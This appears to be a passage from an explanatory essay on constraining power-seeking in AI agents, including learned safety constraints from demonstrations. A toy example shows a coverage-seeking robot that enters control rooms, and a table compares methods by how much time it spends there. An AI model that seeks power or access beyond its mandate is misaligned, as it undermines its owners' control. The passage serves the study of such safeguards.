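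Subramanian and colleagues address a different source of uncertainty, having few demonstrations. The user chooses a confidence level, and the algorithm returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. With few demonstrations, the constraint is very strict and the resulting policy performs badly, a sign that the user should collect more. The guarantee applies to the rules the demonstrators were following, so it doesn't cover a rule that nobody has needed yet.

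Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, drop the assumption that the learner knows what the demonstrators want. The demonstrators may have different aims as long as they obey the same constraints. If two demonstrators each stay within a cap on average cost, any mixture of their behaviour does too. They therefore count a policy as safe only if its totals are a mixture of the demonstrators' totals, and prove that this is the largest set of policies that a learner can know to be safe without further assumptions.

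Suppose five cleaners each spend all day in a different ordinary room. A coverage seeker can then spend a fifth of its time in each, with an entropy of ln 5 ≈ 1.61, and can't enter a control room. But if the designer adds a recording of a caretaker who divides the day between the two control rooms, the mixtures include policies that spend all their time there. The coverage seeker then spreads its time evenly over all seven rooms, which puts it in the control rooms 28.6% of the time, slightly more than when the owners charged only for hazards. The caretaker broke no rule, because the owners trust the caretaker with the lifts. The method fails here because it assumes the same constraints apply to everybody, including the robot.

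### What the designer has to know

The table compares how much knowledge each constraint demands before training starts. The last column gives the control rooms' share in the examples above.

| Constraint | What the designer must know in advance | Time in control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for named rooms or tools | Everything in the building that confers power | 3%, but more time in any room left off the list |
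| Charge for empowerment | Which actions and effects to count | Close to an ordinary room's share |
| Attainable utility preservation | What the robot could still achieve if it did nothing | About 27.7% |
| Charge for possible harm | What each outcome is worth to the owners, and the robot's worst action in each state | 10.3% |
| Limit on distance from a reference policy | One acceptable policy that neither visits nor holds much power | 9.8% |
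| Learned constraint | People who had the robot's access, something to gain from using it, and the same permissions | 0%, or 28.6% with the caretaker |

With a reference policy or demonstrations, the designer does not have to foresee routes to power, which nobody seems able to do in a rich environment. Yudkowsky's preference for permitted categories over forbidden ones supports the same approach. However, the designer needs examples of acceptable behaviour that already reach most of the places she wants the robot to see, and the more complete those examples are, the less she needs a coverage drive to find the rest.
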